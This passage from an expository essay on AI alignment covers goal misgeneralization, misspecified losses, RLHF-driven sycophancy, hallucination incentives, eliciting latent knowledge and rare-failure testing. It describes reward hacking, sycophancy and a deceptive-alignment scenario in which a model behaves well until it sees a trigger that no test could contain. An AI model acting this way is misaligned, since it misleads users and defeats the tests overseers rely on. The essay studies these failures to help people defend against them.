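For a large model, nobody has a suitable list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check, which is to also score failing agents on the goal they are suspected of pursuing. A high score on that goal, which training never used, is evidence that the agents were still capable.

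Goal misgeneralization also differs from misspecification, where the reward favours behaviour that the developers don't want. The CoinRun agent was trained on a correct reward, given only for getting the coin, but later scored badly on that same reward, so its failure belongs to the shift gap. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that if the intended goal and a substantially different one can't be told apart in the training environment, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

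The pneumonia classifier fits these categories less well. It scores one image at a time, so it takes no series of actions that could show its skills separately from its goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning. They think the distinction matters for agents because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

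### Evidence from language-model agents

The clearest demonstrations still come from small game-playing agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin experiment. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older example involving a language model, Gopher, which had to evaluate expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher asked a needless question even when an expression contained no unknowns. It had apparently learned to always ask something first.

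*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its goal in every trial. In another version, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. The result resembles the Langosco team's experiment with keys and chests, in which an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys it did not need. But the language-model agent was distracted from a goal it could otherwise reach, which is a weaker failure than pursuing a different goal. The researchers also did not trace the behaviour to particular training data.

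Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin had always been on the right because they had designed every level. A strict test would be hard to build for a large language model, because nobody can list everything that coincided with good behaviour in its training. One likely example is the approval of the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that even a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions in a long task. Scoring each step instead of only the final answer helps in mathematics, but according to the review there is no evidence yet that it detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

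### Invariant risk minimization and worst-group training

If developers don't know Q, they can try to use differences within the training data. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose the photographs come equally from two farms, and backgrounds match the label 98.5% of the time on one and 97.5% on the other. The probability of a cow given grass then differs between the farms, so the best score to attach to grass differs too. The probability of a cow given an outline is the same on both, so IRM should keep the outline and drop the grass. IRM needs a loss that depends on probabilities, such as the logistic loss, because the best yes-or-no rule for using the background is the same on both farms: "cow if there is grass". If backgrounds matched equally often on both farms, IRM would have no basis for dropping grass.

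*Worst-group training*, also called group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average with the loss of the group that does worst:

minimize over f the largest of R_1(f), …, R_k(f)

If the groups are photographs with matching and mismatching backgrounds, the grass rule has error rates of 0% and 100%, and the shape rule has 3% in each, so worst-group training chooses the shape rule. But if the groups are the two farms, the grass rule has error rates of 1.5% and 2.5%, both below the shape rule's 3%, so worst-group training chooses the grass rule, as ERM does. The method helps only if someone has divided the data so that the unwanted rule's errors are concentrated in one group.

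### How these methods compare with ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared carefully tuned ERM with IRM, worst-group training and six other methods. The study used seven image datasets, each divided into *domains* such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It trained 45,900 networks, each on all the domains in a dataset but one, and tested them on the domain left out. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for worst-group training and 67.2% for the best method.

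They suspect that ERM did better than in earlier studies because they used larger networks, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. Augmentation can remove a misleading feature. For example, if random recolouring makes grass and sand look alike, a detector cannot rely on their colour.

Their results also show that choosing a method's settings by accuracy on the training domains can bring back ERM's reliance on patterns that hold only in those domains. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the connection between colour and label changes from domain to domain. When the researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the training domains, every method scored about 52%. When they chose the settings by accuracy on the test domain, which developers don't have in practice, IRM scored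 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could find a better model, but validation data from the training domains could not be used to identify it, because using colour raises accuracy on that data as much as on the training data.

A tie on these benchmarks is weak evidence that ERM works well when features are misleading. Zhu, Deng and colleagues explain that in most of the image sets a single classifier works well in every domain, which makes pooling the data hard to beat. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger criticism that on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate under the training conditions are also more accurate under the new ones. With the cow detector, the opposite happens, and the rule that makes fewer errors in training makes more errors in use. A benchmark where this reversal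 doesn't occur contains no shift that makes relying on a feature like grass less accurate.

Average accuracy may hide the effects of such shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models that are more accurate in training conditions are less accurate in new conditions. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples. Such a search might find some subsets by chance, but the examples in the reported subsets also have related content, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

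In comparisons from 2026, IRM still has little advantage over ERM on ordinary images. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which kept the image features fixed so that only the training objective differed, IRM and ERM scored within half a percentage point of each other on three of the same image sets. The paper's own method gained about 2 to 4 points. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method on one set, so ERM no longer always scores highest. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods like IRM and worst-group training suit simple cues that shift strongly, such as the colour of a digit, and have more trouble with complicated, subtle shifts. Even on its version of Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by only 3 points with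 500 examples and 1 point with 2,000.

The largest recent comparison covers models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialized methods improve only marginally on ERM. This slightly understates the gains in some tests. The best method diagnosed motor faults under new operating conditions with 78.23% accuracy, compared with 69.90% for ERM. But no method won consistently, and one that did very well at recognizing actions in kitchens came last on the motors, slightly behind ERM. It would therefore have been hard to choose a method without data from the new conditions. A model trained directly on such data scored 99.87%, so the choice would have mattered much less if that data had been available.

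## When the loss measures the wrong thing

The misspecification gap, L(f) − R_Q(f), would remain even if the railway company had unlimited photographs from its own line and a perfect search. The company can narrow this gap by assigning a loss of, say, 50 to a missed cow and 1 to a false alarm, because both mistakes are easy to recognize and someone can estimate how much harm each does. The problem is harder when nobody can write down what counts as a mistake, or reliably recognize one.

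### Proof checkers and software tests

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe theorem proving as an exceptional case in which the gap can disappear. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid proof. If the goal is a valid proof of a given statement, and the model earns a reward of 1 when a sound checker accepts its proof and 0 otherwise, the loss and the intended loss agree on every possible output. Any output that earns the reward is then a valid proof, even if nobody anticipated it.

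The agreement covers only that goal. Someone still has to translate the theorem into the formal language, and a mistake there can produce a different statement that is much easier to prove. A mathematician may also want a proof that people can learn from, which the checker doesn't measure.

Software tests are a weaker check because they run a program only on selected inputs. A model asked to speed up some code may write a version that passes every test but has a bug on an input no test covers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this can happen without the model being deceptive, since optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough.

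### Predicting the next token

The loss for next-token prediction measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer some question are correct and 30% repeat a common misconception. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A more truthful model that gives the misconception a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of about 1.39. Training on more text of the same kind only brings the model's probability for the misconception closer to 0.3. Training a model to imitate human drivers has the same drawback, since many people roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop.

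In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They study *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods. For example, when they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The argument compares writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. A classifier sees either a valid text from the training distribution or a random member of E, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. Any language model can serve as this classifier if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

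error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on Is-It-Valid) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often such texts really occur.

If the classifier accepts an error, the language model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, and so sometimes produces it. If the classifier rejects many valid texts, the language model gives too little probability to much of what people write. Little of the missing probability can go to valid texts below the threshold if there are far fewer valid texts than errors, and δ limits how much can go to texts above the threshold. The rest goes to errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together.

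Birthdays show how large the effect can be. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no pattern reveals it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. To estimate how often such people come up, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the figure to about 18% with 100 million examples and a δ of zero.

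Part of this problem comes from the estimation gap, because unlimited error-free text would contain every birthday. The choice of loss affects what a model does when it doesn't know a birthday. When the text states a date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of about 5.9, while one that gives 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5.

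Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it would predict ordinary text very badly. Later training could teach a language model to abstain more often, but they argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

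"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores 0. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The paper recommends changing the main benchmarks this way because developers would give a few separate hallucination tests much less weight. Guessing does maximize the expected score when wrong answers lose no points, but that doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from such scoring. Someone also has to choose t, which should presumably be higher for questions about drug dosages than for a pub quiz.

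### Ratings from people

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The comparisons record which answers people liked, but people can't always tell whether an answer is right. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a polished, agreeable answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should hear something else.

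*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models, including the now old GPT-4o, with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of cases where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the user's actions 51% of the time. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In all three of the study's experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality. When the user is wrong, training on such a rating would reward the model for reinforcing the mistake.

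OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

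More ratings would not solve this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens with unlimited ratings. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that confirms a user's mistake to one that corrects it. A standard reward model chooses its scores r so that

Pr(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The confirming answer therefore scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.41β), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model confirmed the mistake 30% of the time and β is 5, the trained model does so about 76% of the time. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

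Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models prefer agreement when the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others, where the reward favoured correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models that had first preferred the correct answer switched to a user's wrong suggestion in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

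The strongest evidence that raters don't simply prefer flattery comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human comparisons. In one set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. In the other two, the difference was 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values.

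This is compatible with a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than human ratings. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

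Removing the bad examples may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which a student model learned from preferences between two teacher models' answers. The student's sycophancy closely tracked the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates, although no example contained explicit sycophantic agreement. Filtering helped only if it removed a large part of the dataset.

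### Low error without a good policy

Even if raters always preferred the right answer, a reward model with low average error could train a bad *policy*, the rule a model uses to choose its outputs. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways.

| Answer | Share of the reward model's training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
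| Correct-looking, with an invented source | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model is wrong only about the last answer, so its average error is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward always invents a source and earns a true reward of 0. Its *regret*, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best policy's, is 1, the largest possible in this example.

In general, if the average error is ε and an answer makes up a share p of the data, the reward model can overrate that answer by as much as ε/p. To rule out the bad policy here, ε would have to be below 0.001. For a language model, nearly every possible long answer is so rare that no realistic ε is small enough. The average error is low on the distribution the reward model learned from, but training on the reward changes how often each answer appears. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits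 the damage, as long as developers don't optimize too hard against the learned reward.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that, in simple control tasks, reward models learned alongside one agent could fail when used to train a new agent from scratch. One likely reason is that the new agent tries things the first one had stopped doing.

### A model that reports what people would believe

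Raters can judge only what they can find out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this limit in a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system carries out the actions whose forecast video people would rate best. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a fake image in front of the camera shows it still in place.

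To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake image. The developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people feel sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

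| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, the reporters have the same loss. If the data also include a case like the third, its label is wrong and the human simulator has the lower loss. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin in a new place were enough to favour the intended goal. Here, extra examples with ordinary human labels can only leave the losses equal or favour the human simulator.

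Christiano and colleagues consider several possible solutions and look for a counterexample to each. In one, a person tampers with the camera and then reports what really happened, which gives better labels. An observer might overlook the trick, so a reporter that imitates the observer would get some labels wrong. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks for every trick a person could think of would fit all the labels and still fail when the AI uses physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

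Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and penalizes the human simulator for its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But a more complex predictor needs a larger dictionary. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, translating "diamond" may be more complex than simulating a person. Penalizing computation time runs into a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues thought it more hopeful because they could not rule out a training set on which honest translation would be faster.

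The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, then held a contest that drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. One proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly after a slight change in the situation. If a thief puts up a fake image faster and faster, the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" once the movement fits between two camera frames, while the translator keeps answering "no". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it only slightly but greatly changes the facts it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly.

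These counterexamples don't show that the rejected methods would fail on the networks developers actually train. The researchers wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected any proposal that failed for one conceivable predictor. Even the simplest method, training a reporter on easy questions, might work in practice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that such a reporter would go on to answer hard questions honestly, since the predictor already contains the relevant information. But developers could not tell from low loss on the easy questions whether it had done so.

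### The case against fitting AI to observed behaviour

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object more broadly to training AI on observed human behaviour before its release, a category that includes RLHF. They apply the standard list of survey errors. The people who give ratings may differ from the people the system will affect, and those who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. Some people tend to say yes, or to pick whichever option comes first. A rating may also be a poor measure of what researchers want to know. A larger dataset reduces random sampling error but none of these other errors. If 60% of the available raters prefer long answers but only 40% of the population do, a million ratings will still give an estimate very close to 60%.

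Their main alternative is *prescriptive* alignment, which starts from explicit principles instead of observations. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them. The stop sign is an example, because the written rule is better than the average driver's behaviour. They also accept learning from observations once a system is in use, when people can more easily separate the corrections from the original model.

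But principles can be misspecified too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading instructions, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. Instructions that emphasized these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that an attractive principle can lead a grader to reward the wrong answers, but not that principles usually do. Rodemann and colleagues' statistical argument is a strong one against treating ratings as an unbiased record of what people want, but it gives less reason to expect written rules to do better in every case.

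### Does a loss have to express the goal?

Some alignment researchers reply that this standard is too strict for a loss function. They see the loss as a teaching tool that only has to steer SGD well on the examples that come up in training, which it can do without scoring every conceivable output correctly. In the example with the invented source, the mistaken score has no effect if the chatbot never writes such an answer during training.

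Experiments support part of this reply. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. Training with this model produced worse policies than training with less accurate reward models that separated the answers more clearly. Early in training, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) also reports that language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, though it used other reward models to measure performance. A score that expresses the goal more faithfully therefore does not always guide training better.

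The reply is less convincing when common outputs are scored wrongly. During training, language models agree with users' mistakes often enough for a biased reward to reinforce the habit, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update. And if a loss is only a teaching tool, a low loss is weaker evidence that the model serves the intended objective, so developers need another way to find out what the model has learned.

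## Average loss and rare disasters

Training lowers a model's average loss, and a few terrible outputs hardly change an average over millions. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still handle emergencies badly, even if the loss function scores every output sensibly.

### Two driving models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with two models that learn to imitate human drivers. Each model assigns probabilities to the paths a driver might take, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path the driver took. On a wide road, drivers go a little to the left or right for no particular reason, so some loss there is unavoidable. They suppose that model A predicts these routine variations slightly better than model B but does worse in a rare hazard, where it assigns a 50% probability to hitting an obstacle.

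Suppose, with made-up numbers, that hazards occur once in 100,000 scenes and that A's average loss on routine scenes is 0.001 lower than B's. In a hazard, A gives the safe manoeuvre a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.99, so their losses are −ln 0.5, about 0.693, and −ln 0.99, about 0.010. Because hazards are so rare, this difference of 0.683 adds only about 0.000007 to A's average loss. A's advantage on routine scenes is nearly 150 times as large, so A has the lower average loss overall. If the cars act on these probabilities, A crashes about five times in a million scenes and B about once in ten million.

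For B to have the lower average loss, hazards would have to make up more than about one scene in 700, or a crash would have to add far more to the loss. If the developers add a penalty of 1,000 for each crash, A's average rises by 0.005 and B's by 0.0001, which gives B the lower average. This narrows the misspecification gap but makes the estimation gap harder to control, because the average becomes much harder to measure. In a test of 100,000 scenes, A has about a 61% chance of not crashing at all, in which case it still looks better than B. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, so when losses can reach 1,000 instead of 1, the same margin requires a million times as many examples.

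### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that this chance was below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a clean record rules out such values of p with 95% confidence. The highest value it leaves open satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a certain complication, its rate could still be as high as 1%.

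For 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of 1.4% because it has to cover every possible error rate. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. Engineers have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of 10^−7 to 10^−9 for life-critical systems on missions of one to ten hours. Establishing the stricter figure by testing alone, with one-hour missions, would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

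Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in use process billions a day. A model with no failures on 3,000 test queries could still fail on one query in 1,000. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them made only one request a week, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,200 times a week. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's interfaces for outside developers handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. If a request takes 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, about three million requests arrive every minute.

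### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so a model may answer the same request safely a thousand times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

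An automatic judge labeled answers as harmful or safe, and its false alarms could inflate the higher figures. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, so false alarms are probably not the main explanation.

Since answering every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much more likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten. In 500 tries, the original has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer, which would give an estimate of zero. The altered model produces about 50,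 each with a weight of about 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. Plain sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably apply to others.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. To check the estimates, they needed events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. An agent can delete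 a company's data in many more ways, and if the altered model rarely uses one of those ways, the estimate will usually be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a score for such estimators that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

These methods estimate the risk of a single request. To forecast the worst of many requests, Jones and colleagues first measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have a probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the group ten times smaller multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the negative logarithm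 falls to about 4.1 for the riskiest 0.001%, a probability of 1.7%. A developer who tests 1,000 requests could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

One study used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The study never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and it assumed that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption is weakest where the forecast matters most, because people trying to misuse a model will look for requests that work.

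### The low-stakes argument

Rare failures matter less if none of them can do much harm. Some alignment researchers use this observation to separate the choice of a loss function from other problems. Their argument has four premises.

1. The stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. Developers care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain.
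2. Training continues on the decisions that actually come up in use.
3. The loss correctly measures how bad each decision was.
4. SGD adapts to new data about as well as it provably does for convex losses.

If all four premises hold, the total loss stays close to that of the best model that SGD could find. A change in conditions causes some bad decisions, but further training corrects the model before they add much to the total loss. Developers then don't have to anticipate every situation, and their main remaining task is to find a loss that makes the third premise true.

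The fourth premise comes from *online learning*, where examples arrive one at a time and the model changes after each. At step t, a model with parameters w_t has the loss ℓ_t(w_t). Its *regret* after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters u, chosen in hindsight:

Regret = [ℓ_1(w_1) + … + ℓ_T(w_T)] − [ℓ_1(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)]

Suppose the losses are convex, the gradients g_t have length at most G, and the search starts at a distance D from u. An SGD step of size η changes the squared distance to u by −2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²|g_t|². By convexity, g_t·(w_t − u) is at least ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u), so whenever the model does much worse than u, the step brings it closer to u. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero. Adding up all the steps therefore gives

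Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = D/(G√T), the right-hand side equals DG√T. If DG is 10, the regret after a million steps is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step. Unlike the guarantees for ERM, this one does not require the examples to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. But it compares the model with a single fixed u, which may itself do badly if conditions keep changing.

In the low-stakes setting, a model that makes T decisions falls short of one that serves the intended objective by a total of at most about ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before it has trained on the results of the first. If ρ is 1, k is 1,000 and T is a billion, the shortfall is at most about 32 million, or 0.03 per decision. Nobody has proved such a bound for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but supporters expect networks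 to behave similarly in practice.

### Irreversible acts, bad feedback and waiting

The first premise fails for agents that can do serious damage in one step. Yang and colleagues' examples are deleting a production database and making an irreversible payment. If one decision can do a million times more damage than before, ρ is a million times larger and the guarantee is a million times weaker. Training on the mistake makes the agent less likely to repeat it but doesn't restore the deleted data.

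Slow feedback has a similar effect through k. If a model writes code with a security hole that nobody notices for a year, it may repeat the mistake in every program it writes that year. Wrong feedback is worse, because the guarantee then applies to the wrong quantity. The stakes were fairly low with the flattering version of GPT-4o because OpenAI could quickly withdraw it, but further training on the same ratings would presumably not have stopped the flattery. Supporters of the argument can accept this, since they regard the choice of loss as the remaining problem. With a bad loss, a situation can still deteriorate through thousands of low-stakes decisions that people do not understand.

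A model is harder to deal with if it behaves well until it gets a rare chance to do something irreversible, as in the scenario known as deceptive alignment. Until then its regret can be zero, so SGD has no bad decision to correct. The argument still holds for low-stakes settings, where no such chance exists, but a long record of good conduct is no evidence that the stakes are low.

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests will probably catch a model that misbehaves at random in one interaction in 1,000. The rule does not apply to a model that misbehaves only when it sees a signal the tests cannot contain, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has yet factored. That model would pass any number of tests, because the tests are not random draws from the situations of use. One proposed remedy is to train and test models in artificial environments that they cannot tell apart from the real one.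 Critics doubt that this is possible for a useful model, which will usually have access to the news and the date. I think they are right about models that browse the internet, though the remedy might work for a narrow tool.

### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs on which the current model fails, add them to the training data with better outputs, train again and repeat. The search usually covers variations on known examples, such as rewordings of a request. If N(z) is the set of permitted variations of an example z, the aim is to

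minimize over f the average over z of [the largest ℓ(f, z′) for z′ in N(z)]

Adding hazards to the training data can reverse the result for the two driving models. If hazards make up a tenth of the training scenes, A's worse performance in them raises its average loss by about 0.068 relative to B's, while its advantage on routine scenes shrinks to 0.0009, so ERM selects B.

Adversarial training works only as well as its search for failures. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. They also used their forecasts to choose which of two models should generate the attacks on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor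 of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

As Yang and colleagues point out, finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure happens. A search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate either, because the rule of three requires random tests. The models that Angell and colleagues tested show that safety training can make harmful answers rare without eliminating them. That may be good enough for many purposes. Developers need the expected harm to be small, and they need a failure probability of zero only if a single failure would be intolerable.

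### Worst-case objectives

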